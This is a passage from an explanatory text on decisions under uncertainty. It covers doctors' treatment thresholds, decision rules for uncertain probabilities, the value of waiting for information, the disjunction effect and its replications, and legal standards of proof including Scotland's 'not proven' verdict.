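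The second correction adds the patient's values. On average, patients regard a bleed as about three-quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. Some would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, so their threshold is 0.3%. A doctor therefore needs to know a patient's values, as well as the medical facts, to tell whether she should take the drug. If she has a 5% risk of a clot, she should take it if her values are average, but not if she thinks a clot and a bleed are equally bad.

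A threshold is also easy to confuse with an error rate. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* warns that a treatment threshold of 12% for tuberculosis in Rwanda doesn't mean 88% of the people treated are free of the disease. The threshold is the lowest probability of disease at which a doctor should treat. Most patients have a probability either far below it, in which case they aren't treated, or far above it.

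### Where doctors set their thresholds

Ebell, Locatelli and Senn (2015), in *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*, measured doctors' thresholds by showing 200 clinicians descriptions of imaginary patients. They varied the probability of disease at random, and the clinicians chose whether to rule the disease out, order tests, or accept the diagnosis. The thresholds for treatment were:

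| | US doctors | Swiss doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart) | 76% | 58% |
| Influenza | 55% | 68% |
| Pneumonia | 48% | 64% |

Only the difference for the heart condition was clearly more than chance. These doctors could order tests first, which may explain why their threshold was as high as 76% for something so dangerous. The figures are the probabilities at which they would treat without testing, which should be higher than the probability at which treating becomes better than doing nothing.

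Thresholds measured in this way may not match the probabilities the doctors had in mind. De Alencastro, Locatelli and colleagues (2020), in *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease*, found that general practitioners began treating appendicitis at a true probability of 69% and bacterial sore throats at 88%. But only 29% of the doctors' own probability estimates for appendicitis and 39% of those for sore throats fell in the right range. The 88% also seems to be an extrapolation, since doctors chose immediate treatment in less than a third of even the high-risk sore throat cases.

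There is better evidence that doctors respond to the stakes. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, told 41 physicians about patients who all had the same 50% chance of a clot in the lungs. When the treatment had a good balance of benefit and harm, 98% of the physicians would give it, but only 39% would when the balance was worse. The change was in the right direction but too large, because treatment still had the better expected result in the second case. The researchers had also explained the threshold rule in their instructions.

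The gap between calculated and stated thresholds is widest for tuberculosis. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023), a review of five studies, reports that calculations put the threshold for treating tuberculosis of the lungs at about 2% to 3%, whereas most doctors say they wouldn't treat below 20% to 50%. Doctors may give more weight to a death caused by unnecessary treatment than to a death from untreated disease, but this can't explain the whole gap. In Rwanda, adding cost and the doctor's regret to the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, but the doctors' own figure was 52.5%.

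It is also doubtful that regret should be included, because a preventable death is just as bad for the patient whichever mistake caused it. Still, the calculations may leave out real harms, such as missing the illness the patient actually has. Doctors also lower their thresholds sharply when delay is dangerous. In a South African survey described by de Rooij and colleagues, doctors would treat an unstable patient for possible tuberculous meningitis at a probability near zero, but wanted a probability of about 80% for a stable hospital patient with possible tuberculosis outside the brain.

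What doctors say may differ from what they do. Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?*, compared several thresholds for giving hospital patients a drug to prevent clots:

| How the researchers found the threshold | Risk of a clot |
|---|---|
| Any net benefit to the patient | 0.3% |
| Benefit worth its cost | 1.0% |
| Doctors' actual prescribing | 1.25% |
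| Doctors' stated opinion | about 5% |

The doctors prescribed the drug at a quarter of the risk they called high, which was close to the cost-effective level, though they apparently didn't know it. Choosing between the two calculated thresholds also means deciding whose losses count. A threshold of 0.3% is best for each patient if cost is ignored, but it means giving the drug to every patient who isn't at high risk of bleeding. The hospital would have to treat more than 1,000 extra people to prevent one more clot or major bleed than it would with a threshold of 0.9%.

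### When the probability is itself unknown

The doctor with the antibiotic often won't have a single probability to compare with her threshold, though she has had one so far. Studies may disagree, or her patient may be unlike the people in any of them. If she can say only that the probability of infection is between 0.1 and 0.4, a threshold of 0.2 seems useless.

Some ranges settle the choice anyway. If the doctor were sure that the probability lay between 0.25 and 0.9, she should treat, and if it lay between 0.05 and 0.15, she shouldn't. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, makes the general point that choosing between two treatments requires knowing only which side of the threshold the probability is on, not its precise value. With a narrow range such as 0.19 to 0.21, she can't tell which side it is on, but this hardly matters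 because the wrong choice would lose at most 0.05 of a point.

The range from 0.1 to 0.4 includes the threshold and is wide enough to matter. These are the expected results at each end:

| | Probability 0.1 | Probability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 8.9 | 8.6 |
| Don't treat | 9.4 | 7.6 |

To maximise expected value, the doctor must decide how much weight to give each probability in the range. If she weights them equally, they average 0.25, and treating has the higher expected value (8.75 against 8.5). If she thinks the low end is more plausible and her average is 0.15, not treating is better (9.1 against 8.85). Her decision depends on weights for which she may have no good evidence.

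She could instead choose the option with the best worst case, a rule called maximin. Both options do worst at the top of the range, 0.4, where treating scores 8.6 and not treating scores 7.6, so she should treat. She needs no weights because the rule uses only the top of the range. If the range were 0.01 to 0.21, maximin would still favour treatment, though treating could gain her patient at most 0.05 of a point and might lose 0.95. Lowering the top of the range to 0.19 would reverse the choice. Manski calls maximin "ultra-conservative", which here means giving more people antibiotics. A cruder version compares the worst single outcomes, 8 with treatment and 4 without. A doctor who followed it would treat even a patient with a one-in-a-million chance of infection.

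Manski is more favourable to a third rule, minimax regret. For each option, the doctor works out the most she could lose by choosing it instead of the other. If she treats, she could lose up to 0.5 of a point, when the probability is really 0.1. If she doesn't, she could lose up to 1 point, when the probability is really 0.4. She picks the option with the smaller maximum loss, so she treats. For the range from 0.01 to 0.21, the maximum loss is 0.95 if she treats and 0.05 if she doesn't, so she shouldn't treat.

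When her only options are to treat or not, this amounts to checking whether the middle of the range is above the threshold. She will therefore always make the same choice as if she had given every probability in the range equal weight, but she doesn't have to believe they are equally likely.

With a range of 0.1 to 0.4, maximin, minimax regret and equal weights all favour treatment, so the doctor can treat without deciding which rule is best. She would change her mind only if she believed the low end was more likely, and she should ask what evidence she has for that. When the rules disagree, minimax regret seems better because it counts what she could lose by treating and by not treating. She can also ask whether a quick test would narrow the range.

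Choosing the range is also a judgment. A doctor who says "0.1 to 0.4" is treating 0.4 as entirely possible and 0.41 as impossible, which she can't actually believe. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, suggest giving each possibility a degree between 0 and 1 instead of ruling it in or out. Someone still has to choose these degrees, which, unlike probabilities, needn't add up to 1. Dominitz and Manski adapt the usual decision rules to include the degrees, then test the results. One test is that taking a possibility more seriously should never count against a choice that would be right if that possibility were true. Expected value and minimax regret always pass, but maximin often fails this test or another basic one. This is another reason not to rely on the worst case alone.

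### Good decisions and good outcomes

The doctor who treats at a 0.3 probability of infection decides well, even though she has a 70% chance of learning later that her patient had no infection and got a rash from unnecessary treatment. A colleague who sends an identical patient home makes a worse decision but will probably get the better outcome, 10 points rather than 9. Anyone who judges such decisions one at a time by their results will usually conclude that the colleague chose better. With the breast cancer drugs, a woman just above the threshold who follows the guideline will seem to have made a mistake about 98% of the time.

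Manski discusses the example of an early trial of the drugs lopinavir and ritonavir for COVID-19. Of 99 severely ill patients who received the drugs, 19 died within 28 days, compared with 25 of the 100 who received only standard care. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers reported that they had observed no benefit. Manski objects that a doctor might reasonably have read the result as suggestive evidence in the drugs' favour, at a time when no standard treatment was notably good. Researchers conventionally limit the chance of a false alarm to 5% whatever the stakes, whereas the threshold for acting depends on the stakes.

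Later in 2020, the much larger RECOVERY trial in Britain found that the drugs did not reduce deaths. This doesn't show that a doctor who prescribed them that spring decided badly. She would have decided badly if she had ignored the side effects or kept prescribing the drugs after the larger trial.

Outcomes are still useful evidence when there are enough of them. If a doctor gives 100 patients a probability of 0.3 and only five turn out to be infected, her estimates are too high and she is treating people she shouldn't. A single case is almost no evidence, though, and a good outcome doesn't excuse a careless estimate. Clifford made this second point about a shipowner whose unsafe ship might have come home safely. To judge a decision fairly, people need to know what the person deciding knew, or could easily have found out, at the time. If the doctor writes down "infection about 0.3, treating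 above 0.2" before the result is known, people can check both numbers later without relying on anyone's memory of how sure she was.

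## When to wait for more information, and how people do it

The doctor with the antibiotic had to decide immediately whether to treat. Usually people can also wait until they know more. Waiting helps only if the new information might change their decision, and even then the harm from the delay may outweigh the benefit of knowing more.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much learning something before choosing improves the expected result of a decision. The simplest case is perfect information, an answer that is always right. Suppose, as before, that treating an infected patient gains 4 points and treating a healthy one loses 1, compared with leaving them untreated. The action threshold is then 0.2.

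At a probability of 0.3, treating now is worth 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5. A doctor who could find out first would treat the patient only if he was infected, which is worth 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. Knowing is therefore worth 0.7 of a point, which is the harm she would otherwise expect to do by treating a healthy patient. At a probability of 0.8, the answer is worth much less, because she will probably treat him anyway:

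| Probability of infection | Best choice without knowing | Expected gain without knowing | Expected gain if she knows first | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | don't treat | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | don't treat | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | either | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | treat | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | treat | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | treat | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.2 |

Finding out whether the patient is infected is worth most when the probability of infection is 0.2, because at that point the doctor has no reason to prefer either choice. It is worth less at 0.5, even though she is least sure of the answer there. So being very unsure of a claim is not in itself a good reason to investigate it.

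No test can be worth more than perfect information. At a probability of 0.8, the doctor can therefore reject any test whose burden on the patient exceeds 0.2 of a point, however accurate it is.

The driver can do the same calculation, measuring the loss in minutes. If there is a 60% chance that the bridge is closed, she should take the detour, which wastes 10 minutes if the bridge is open. There is a 40% chance of that, so a reliable answer would save her 4 minutes on average. A one-minute phone call is worth making, but if the authority's line doesn't open for another 15 minutes, she should set off.

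### What waiting costs

Now suppose the doctor can get a perfect answer, but the laboratory takes two days. The infection does some damage in that time, so treating an infected patient after the wait gains only 3 points. If the probability of infection is 0.3, waiting is worth 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, which is better than the 0.5 from treating now. At 0.8, waiting is worth 2.4 and treating now is worth 3.0, so she should treat now.

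An infected patient loses 1 point by waiting, and a healthy patient avoids losing 1 point, so waiting is better when the probability of infection is below 0.5. In general, if an infected patient loses *D* points from delay and a healthy one loses *H* from unnecessary treatment, the doctor should wait when the probability of infection is below *H* / (*H* + *D*). If a faster infection makes the loss from delay 3 points over the two days, she should wait only when the probability is below 1 / (1 + 3), or 0.25.

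She may be able to act while she waits for more information. She could take a sample, start the antibiotic at once, and stop it if the result is negative. If two days of unnecessary pills harm a healthy patient by 0.3 of a point, this plan is worth 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.99 at a probability of 0.3, slightly more than waiting. It works because she can stop the pills partway, which she couldn't do with an operation.

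### When a test is worth doing

Real tests are sometimes wrong, and Pauker and Kassirer allowed for this in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), five years after they published their rule for treatment. They derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the "testing" threshold, a doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, she should treat without testing. Between the two, she should test and let the result decide.

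Suppose a test gives a positive result for 90% of infected patients (its sensitivity) and a negative result for 90% of healthy ones (its specificity). Each patient tested loses 0.1 of a point from discomfort. Out of 100 patients with a 0.3 probability of infection, 30 are infected, and the test detects 27 of them, who gain 4 points each, or 108 in total. Of the 70 healthy patients, 7 also test positive and lose 1 point each from treatment they don't need. Subtracting another 10 points for the discomfort of testing everyone leaves 91 points, compared with 50 for treating everyone untested and 0 for treating nobody.

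For any probability *p*, the expected gain per patient is:

- treat nobody: 0
- treat everybody: 4*p* − (1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 1
- test, and treat those who test positive: 3.6*p* − 0.1(1 − *p*) − 0.1 = 3.7*p* − 0.2

Testing is better than treating nobody if 3.7*p* > 0.2, so *p* must be above about 5%. It is better than treating everybody if 3.7*p* − 0.2 > 5*p* − 1, so *p* must be below about 62%. The doctor should test when *p* is between those two figures and treat without testing when it is higher.

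Sometimes a doctor should treat a patient without testing him, even when a test is available. Suppose the probability of infection is 80%. Out of 100 such patients, the test will miss 8 of the 80 who are infected and correctly clear 18 of the 20 who are not. A patient with a negative result therefore still has about a 31% chance (8 in 26) of being infected, which is above the action threshold of 20%. The doctor should treat him whatever the result, so the test would cause him discomfort with no benefit. It could also harm him if she took a negative result at face value and sent him home.

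At 65%, a negative result would lower the probability to about 17%, so the test could change her decision. She still shouldn't order it, because it would improve the average result by only about 0.055 of a point, and its unpleasantness and danger would take away 0.1. A more unpleasant or dangerous test is worth doing over a narrower range of probabilities, and if this one took away more than 0.64 of a point, it would never be worth doing.

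### Steps that cannot be undone

Waiting has an extra advantage, known as quasi-option value, when one of the options is permanent. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described it in 1974, as did Claude Henry. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains it with the example of a forest.

The owner can clear the forest for farming or leave it standing. Farming has a predictable value, but nobody yet knows whether the forest contains anything valuable, such as plants with useful genes. Suppose farming is worth 60 in the first period and 100 in the second. The standing forest is worth 20 in the first period. In the second, it has a 40% chance of being worth 250 and a 60% chance of being worth 20, and researchers will know which by then.

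| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Clear the forest now | 60 + 100 = 160 |
| Keep it for good | 20 + 0.4 × 250 + 0.6 × 20 = 132 |
| Keep it for now, then decide | 20 + 0.4 × 250 + 0.6 × 100 = 180 |

If the owner compares only the first two plans, she will clear the forest. Waiting is better by 20, which is the quasi-option value, because she can still clear the forest later but can't get it back once it's gone.

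The benefit of waiting depends on learning something. If nobody is going to study the forest, the owner will face the same uncertainty in the second period. Her best choice then is to keep the forest again, for a total of 132, which is 28 less than she would get by clearing it now. As the OECD chapter points out, delay gains nothing when it can't resolve the ignorance. Anyone who proposes to wait should be able to say what they expect to find out, and how.

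The advantage of waiting also depends on the step being hard to undo. Suppose the owner could restore the forest instantly and for free, and researchers could learn its value from similar land next door. She should then clear it now, earn 60 from farming, and restore it if it proves valuable. This plan is worth 60 + 0.4 × 250 + 0.6 × 100 = 220. Most real cases fall between fully reversible and irreversible. A cleared forest may grow back looking much the same but with different species.

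Waiting can also have irreversible effects. A government that postpones spending on climate change may avoid wasting money it can't recover, but warming in the meantime may do permanent damage. The argument for keeping options open then supports both waiting and acting, so the government has to compare the possible losses from each.

Adding quasi-option value to the forest's side of the account would count it twice, because the figure of 180 already includes it. An owner who lists "wait, then decide" among her plans doesn't need to calculate it separately. It may also be small. The OECD chapter cites a study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

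### The sure-thing principle

People can sometimes tell in advance that an answer would not change their decision. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage gave the example of a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and considers the next presidential election relevant. He asks himself whether he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, then whether he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and decides that he would in both cases. So he should buy without waiting for the election.

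According to Savage's sure-thing principle, if someone would prefer one option to another knowing that an event had happened, and would also prefer it knowing that the event had not happened, they should prefer it when they don't know whether it happened. The same reasoning by cases solves the puzzle of Jack, Anne and George, where it is applied to a claim instead of a choice.

The election may still affect how much money the businessman makes. Bastardi and Shafir (1998), in *On the Pursuit and Misuse of Useless Information*, distinguish information that is merely relevant from information that could change the decision, which they call instrumental. Someone who will go fishing in any weather may enjoy the trip less in the rain, but doesn't need a forecast to decide whether to go, though they might need one to decide whether to take a coat.

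The principle applies only when the choice doesn't affect the event. The businessman's purchase won't change who becomes president, but revising for an exam makes a student more likely to pass. So the principle doesn't support skipping revision on the grounds that it will have been unnecessary if she passes and wasted if she fails.

### A holiday before the exam results

In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* (1992), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir tested whether people follow the principle. Students imagined that they had just taken a tough exam, were tired, and had been offered a five-day Christmas holiday in Hawaii at an exceptionally low price. They could buy it, turn it down, or pay a non-refundable $5 to keep the offer open until the day after tomorrow. One group read that they had passed, another that they had failed, and a third that they would not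 get their result until after the offer ended, unless they paid to extend it. *Classical Logical versus Quantum Conceptual Thought* (2008) repeats the wording of the problem and the share of each group that bought the holiday.

| | Bought the holiday | Paid $5 to decide later |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 54% | 30% |
| Failed | 57% | 31% |
| Result unknown | 32% | 61% |

Most students bought the holiday whether they had passed or failed, but fewer than a third bought it when they didn't know their result. Tversky and Shafir called this the disjunction effect, because the uncertain students knew only that they had passed or failed, which is a disjunction (an "or" claim). This happens because people like to have a reason for what they choose. A student who has passed can see the holiday as a reward, and one who has failed can see it as a consolation. A student who doesn't know has no clear reason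 to go, even though she would have one once she knew, whatever the result.

They found the same pattern with a gamble, which *A Unified Theory of Human Judgements and Decision-Making under Uncertainty* describes as an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. Students imagined that they had played once and could play again. According to *New Empirical Evidence on Disjunction Effect and Cultural Dependence* (2017), 69% of the 98 students wanted to play again after a win and 59% after a loss, but only 36% when they didn't know whether they had won.

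The holiday figures are weaker evidence than they look, because each comes from a different group of students. Some students might want a holiday only as a reward, and others only as a consolation. Suppose 32% would go in either case, 22% only if they passed and 25% only if they failed. Then 54% would buy after passing and 57% after failing, as in the experiment, yet only 32% should buy without knowing the result. The 47% whose choice depends on the result would have good reason to pay $5 to find out. That may not be what happened, but the percentages alone can't rule it out.

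Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Replication*, repeated both problems with 890 people recruited online. They measured the effect with Cramér's V, which is 0 if people's choices have no connection with what they know and 1 if the connection is as strong as possible. V was 0.30 for the holiday, compared with 0.22 in the original study, but only 0.11 for the gamble, compared with 0.26. The 95% confidence interval for the gamble ran from −0.07 to 0.20, so there may be no effect. Anton Kühberger and colleagues had also failed to find an effect for gambles in 2001.

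Some of the 890 participants answered every version of a problem instead of just one, and their results were very similar. This makes it harder to dismiss the holiday effect as an accident of comparing different people. The gamble should probably no longer count as evidence that people break the sure-thing principle.

### Whether the wording causes the effect

Bagassi and Macchi (2006), in *Pragmatic Approach to Decision Making under Uncertainty*, argue that uncertainty has little to do with either result. They think the text of each problem introduces an irrelevant goal, and report that the effect depends on this goal and not on whether people know the outcome. For example, the offer to hold the price for $5 gives students a goal other than a holiday. As with the imaginary Public Affairs Act, the question itself may mislead people. A cooperative reader who is told that the exam result is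 on its way, and is offered a cheap way to wait for it, may conclude that the result ought to matter.

The original figures offer them some support, because about 30% of the students who already knew their exam result still paid $5 to put off the decision. A cheap delay must therefore have had some appeal besides learning the result. Someone who is tired, for example, might sensibly pay $5 to sleep on an expensive purchase.

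But wording doesn't seem to explain everything. Bastardi and Shafir asked students to imagine that they wanted a CD player, on sale for $120, just after their amplifier had broken. When the students knew the repair would cost them $90, 91% would buy the CD player. When they didn't know whether they would pay $90 or nothing, only 74% would buy it, even though they were certain to be at least as well off as the first group. The problem gave them no option to wait, so such an option couldn't have misled them. They could still have taken the mention of a possible repair bill as a hint that it mattered.

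### How useless information changes the choice

Bastardi and Shafir found that waiting a day for an answer that should make no difference can lead people to a different decision. In one problem, 140 students imagined an interesting course that they would have no other chance to take. The excellent professor who normally taught it was on leave, and a less popular one was replacing him. Even so, 82% said they would register. In a separate group, everyone said they would register if the excellent professor was teaching.

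Another 149 students read that they would learn tomorrow which professor would teach the course. More than 80% should have registered at once, since they would want the course with either professor. This time the groups can safely be compared, because hardly anybody would take the course only if the worse professor was teaching it. But 56% chose to wait. When they learned that it would be the less popular professor, nearly half of those who had waited turned the course down. Overall, 29% turned it down, compared with 18% of those who had known from the start.

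The effect was larger when students played a loan officer with a mortgage application from a recent graduate who had left a $5,000 debt unpaid for three months. Only 29% of the students who knew the amount from the start approved the mortgage. Others read that the debt was either $5,000 or $25,000, and 75% of them waited to find out which. When they learned it was $5,000, most of those who had waited were relieved and approved the loan, which brought approvals in the whole group to 56%.

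A $5,000 debt may simply look smaller next to $25,000. That can't explain the result for the course, though, because both groups of students had read about both professors. Further versions of the CD player problem help to show what does. In all of them, people eventually learned that they had to pay $90 for the repair:

| How people learned about the $90 | Bought the CD player |
|---|---|
| They knew from the start | 91% |
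| They read that the cost was uncertain, then that it was $90 | 75% |
| They could wait a day because the shops were closed | 77% |
| They could wait a day to find out the cost | 55% |

Just reading about the uncertainty made some people less willing to buy, which fits Bagassi and Macchi's point about wording. Choosing to wait for the answer had a further effect. In the last two versions, about 70% of people waited, and all of them got the same news the next day. Most of those who had waited because the shops were closed then bought the CD player, but most of those who had waited to find out the cost did not.

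Bastardi and Shafir think that people partly infer what they want from what they have done. A shopper who has waited to hear about a repair bill infers that the bill matters to her, and if the news is bad, she acts on it. People make the same inference about others. When asked to predict a loan officer's decision, 70% expected the officer to approve the mortgage after waiting to learn that the debt was $5,000, but only 20% expected approval if the officer had known the amount all along.

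Many people wait for information that can't change their decision. About 70% waited to learn whether the repair would cost nothing or $90. If the answer could change their decision, $90 must be too much for them, and they would have no reason to care whether a repair cost $90 or $180. So no more than about 30% should have waited when the repair would cost either $90 or $180, but 92% did.

These were imaginary choices, but two smaller experiments used real ones. In the first, 45 students could enter a raffle for a cassette player, with the winner paying a reduced price. Among those who knew the price would be $30, 57% entered. Among those who first heard that it would be either $10 or $30, and could wait until the end of class to learn which, only 23% ended up entering at $30. In the second, 133 students received an offer of $2 out of $10 from someone they believed was another student. They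 could accept it, or reject it and leave both with nothing. When they knew the offer from the start, 20% rejected it. When they could either give up their right to reject or wait to see the offer, 35% ended up rejecting it.

This mistake is hard to notice while making it. Someone who waits for a fact and then acts on it will remember the fact as decisive, so the wait will seem worthwhile. Bastardi and Shafir call such errors "self-erasing". A person can guard against them by writing down, before the answer arrives, what they will do in each case. If they would do the same thing in every case, they can stop waiting.

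### Waiting to feel confident

Some people delay even when there is nothing to find out. In *Weighing waiting*, Duncan, Wengrovitz and colleagues (2007) gave 160 students the course problem and another 160 the CD player problem. They varied the risk of waiting for the course, which had either six seats left or one, and the price of waiting for the CD player, which the shop would hold for either $5 or $25. Half the students didn't know who would teach the course or whether they would have to pay for the repair, while the other half already knew the bad news. All could put off deciding until the next day.

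| | Waited when they didn't know | Waited when they knew the bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Course, six seats left | 48% | 32% |
| Course, one seat left | 0% | 21% |
| CD player, $5 to hold it | 35% | 43% |
| CD player, $25 to hold it | 3% | 27% |

Reassuringly, the first column shows that almost nobody waited for a useless answer when they risked losing the course or $25. The second column is odder, because many students would still pay to delay even though they had no new facts to wait for. When the cost of waiting was low, the differences between the columns were small enough to be due to chance, so much of what looks like a wish for information may simply be hesitation.

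Duncan and colleagues suggest that these students lacked confidence in their own preference. When the excellent professor might still teach, registering looks clearly better than not. When the less popular one is certain to teach, the two options seem close, and people struggle to commit. But if the options really are close, choosing the wrong one loses little, so it makes no sense to pay $25 to think for another day. The explanation is plausible but needs a more direct test, since the researchers didn't measure confidence, and each percentage comes from about 40 people making an imaginary choice.

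Eliaz and Schotter (2010), in *Paying for confidence*, found something similar with real money. They hid $20 in one of two boxes. Depending on a fact that the players didn't know, box A had either a 100% or a 60% chance of containing the money. Box A was the better choice in both cases, so knowing the fact couldn't help anyone choose. Even so, 18 of 23 players paid 50 cents to learn it before they chose.

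A second group first had to say which box they would pick in each case. This should have shown them that the information was useless, but 11 of 21 still paid for it. The drop from 78% to 52% could be chance in groups this small. Players in a third group could buy the same information only after choosing a box, and just one of 21 did. So the players don't seem to have been buying it out of curiosity. Eliaz and Schotter conclude that people will pay to feel confident when they choose.

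Feeling confident may well be worth 50 cents to someone. Paying for confidence becomes a problem when other people bear the cost, as when a doctor orders a test that won't affect the treatment. Eliaz and Schotter mention several studies that raise this concern about doctors, and quote a 1995 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* saying that doctors must "become increasingly comfortable with uncertainty". Doctors may also over-test for other reasons, such as fear of being sued.

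### Imagining each case

Tversky and Shafir reported that people follow the sure-thing principle once they are aware of what they would choose in each case. Later experiments by Esponda and Vespa (2023), in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, support this for other kinds of decision, but also show that a hint is not enough to make people aware of this. Their 1,164 participants faced five well-known problems in which a choice matters only if a particular event happens.

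In one of these problems, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are yellow or blue in unknown proportions. A player draws one ball. The first option pays $10 if it is red or blue, and the second pays $10 if it is yellow or blue. A blue ball pays $10 either way, so the choice matters only if the ball is not blue. Some participants saw the problem in this form. Others read that they would get $10 if the ball was blue, and had to choose between betting on red or on yellow in case it wasn't. The two forms offer the same bets, so anyone who answers them differently breaks the sure-thing principle.

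Between 20% and 70% of people broke it, depending on the problem. In four of the five problems, asking people to choose within the case that mattered also roughly halved the number of answers that conflict with standard decision theory. A few people moved in the opposite direction. In two of the problems, the researchers instead just told people that the choice mattered only in that case, but this did not reduce the conflicting answers by more than chance could explain.

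So people may fully understand that only one event matters and still not imagine themselves in it. For someone wondering whether to wait, asking "Will the exam result affect my decision?" is therefore less useful than asking two more concrete questions: "I have just heard that I passed. Do I buy the holiday?" and "I have just heard that I failed. Do I buy it?"

### Stopping too soon

People who wait for useless answers may also decide before looking at much evidence. In 2018 Nadav Klein and Ed O'Brien published seven studies showing that people expect to examine more information than they use before making up their minds, whether about a new food or a political candidate. As a result, people tend to gather too much information for themselves and prepare too much for others. FORRT's *People use less information than they think to make up their minds*, part of a public record of repeated experiments,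 lists one replication, from 2024. The replication succeeded, and it was part of a project in which only 14 of 26 replications found a clear effect in the original direction.

Someone who plans to read ten reviews before buying a heater may form a firm opinion after two, and then learn nothing from the other eight that changes it. Reading those eight was a waste of time if two were enough. If two were too few, she made up her mind too early, and waiting longer won't help unless she is still willing to change it.

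Confidence is a poor guide to which of these has happened. In *The illusion of information adequacy* (2024), participants recommended whether a school with a failing water supply should merge with another. Some read the whole case, and others read only half, in which most of the arguments favored one side. On a scale from 0 to 1, those who read half were more confident in their recommendation (0.71) than those who read everything (0.65). Confidence fell to 0.67 among those who read half and were later shown the rest.

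Their confidence was understandable, because one-sided evidence points more clearly to an answer, and nobody had told them that half the evidence was missing. But someone who reads several good reasons for a merger and none against it can still ask what the opponents would say. The answer might well have changed the recommendation, so it was more worth waiting for than a repair bill that will not affect the purchase.

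## How much certainty law, health and environmental policy require

Courts and regulators make decisions that bind other people, so they often settle in advance how strong the evidence must be and what happens if it falls short. A shopper buying a heater, by contrast, can decide for herself how many reviews to read first.

### Standards of proof in court

In most civil cases, such as a claim for unpaid rent, the claimant wins if the claim is more likely true than false. English lawyers call this standard the balance of probabilities. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the side with the burden of proof, normally the claimant, loses. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

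The action threshold helps explain the difference. Wrongly making a tenant pay £1,000 is about as bad as wrongly leaving a landlord £1,000 short, so the threshold in a civil case should be about 0.5. Convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10 / (10 + 1), or about 0.91. But courts generally avoid giving jurors a numerical threshold.

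In October 1995 a Los Angeles jury found the former American football player O. J. Simpson not guilty of murdering Nicole Brown Simpson and Ronald Goldman. In February 1997 a civil jury held him responsible for the killings. The second jury heard some different evidence, but even if the evidence had been identical, someone who put the probability of guilt at 0.8 could have agreed with both verdicts.

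Passing the threshold isn't always enough to win a case. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. The organisers sue one spectator for the price of a ticket, with no other evidence. The probability that he didn't pay is 0.501, yet few people think he should lose. If he did, the organisers could use the same evidence to win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who had paid. As with the lottery ticket, people want evidence about this case, such as a witness who saw him climb the fence.

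A juror may vote "not guilty" because she is convinced that the accused was in another city, or because she thinks he probably did it but has a reasonable doubt. Nobody can tell from the verdict alone which of these the jury believed. In a 2008 child protection case, the British judge Lord Hoffmann explained that when the law requires proof of a fact, there is "no room for a finding that it might have happened". If the court is in doubt, the burden of proof decides the matter, and the court treats the unproved claim as false for the purposes of the case, without having to believe that it is false. People outside the court are therefore mistaken if they read "not guilty" as either "known to be innocent" or "got away with it".

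### Scotland's "not proven" verdict

Scottish juries used to be able to return a verdict of "not proven" as well as "guilty" or "not guilty". Jackson, Curley and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of verdict system on juror decisions*, trace this verdict to the seventeenth century, when juries began to rule only on whether particular facts were "proven" or "not proven", and the judge decided whether the accused was guilty. Juries later went back to giving overall verdicts but kept "not proven" as a second kind of acquittal, with the same legal effect as "not guilty". The law did not define the difference between the two, and judges tended not to explain it.

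"Not proven" looked like a verdict of "unknown", but "not guilty" also covered doubt. In theory, adding "not proven" should not have changed the number of convictions, because a juror who was sure of guilt should have chosen "guilty" whatever the other options were, and everyone else should have acquitted.

The Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research*, published in October 2019, studied 64 mock juries. Each watched an hour-long film of a rape or assault trial, then had up to 90 minutes to reach a verdict. Half the juries could choose "not proven".

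| | Two verdicts | Three verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Jurors who favoured "guilty" before discussion | 38% | 28% |
| Jurors who favoured "guilty" after discussion | 31% | 22% |
| Juries that convicted | 3 of 32 | 4 of 32 |
| Juries that acquitted | 24 of 32 | 26 of 32 |

Of the 26 acquittals by juries offered three verdicts, 24 were "not proven". The third option made individual jurors less likely to favour conviction, but it made no clear difference to whether whole juries convicted. With 32 juries in each group, the study could have detected only a large difference. After discussion, the effect on individual jurors was statistically significant only for the assault trial.

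Jackson and colleagues combined the results of ten mock trials, involving 1,778 jurors in total, and found that the third verdict lowered the odds of a juror convicting by about 40%. If 38% of jurors would convict when choosing between two verdicts, about 27% would convict when choosing among three. Of the 1,778 jurors, 863 came from the Scottish Government's study, so the finding is only partly independent of that study.

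In one experiment, jurors could choose only between "proven" and "not proven". They convicted about as often as jurors under the three-verdict Scottish system, and less often than jurors choosing between "guilty" and "not guilty". So the wording may matter more than the number of options. Some jurors may be reluctant to call a person "not guilty" when they think he probably did it, and may convict him despite their doubts. "Not proven" lets them acquit without seeming to say he is innocent.

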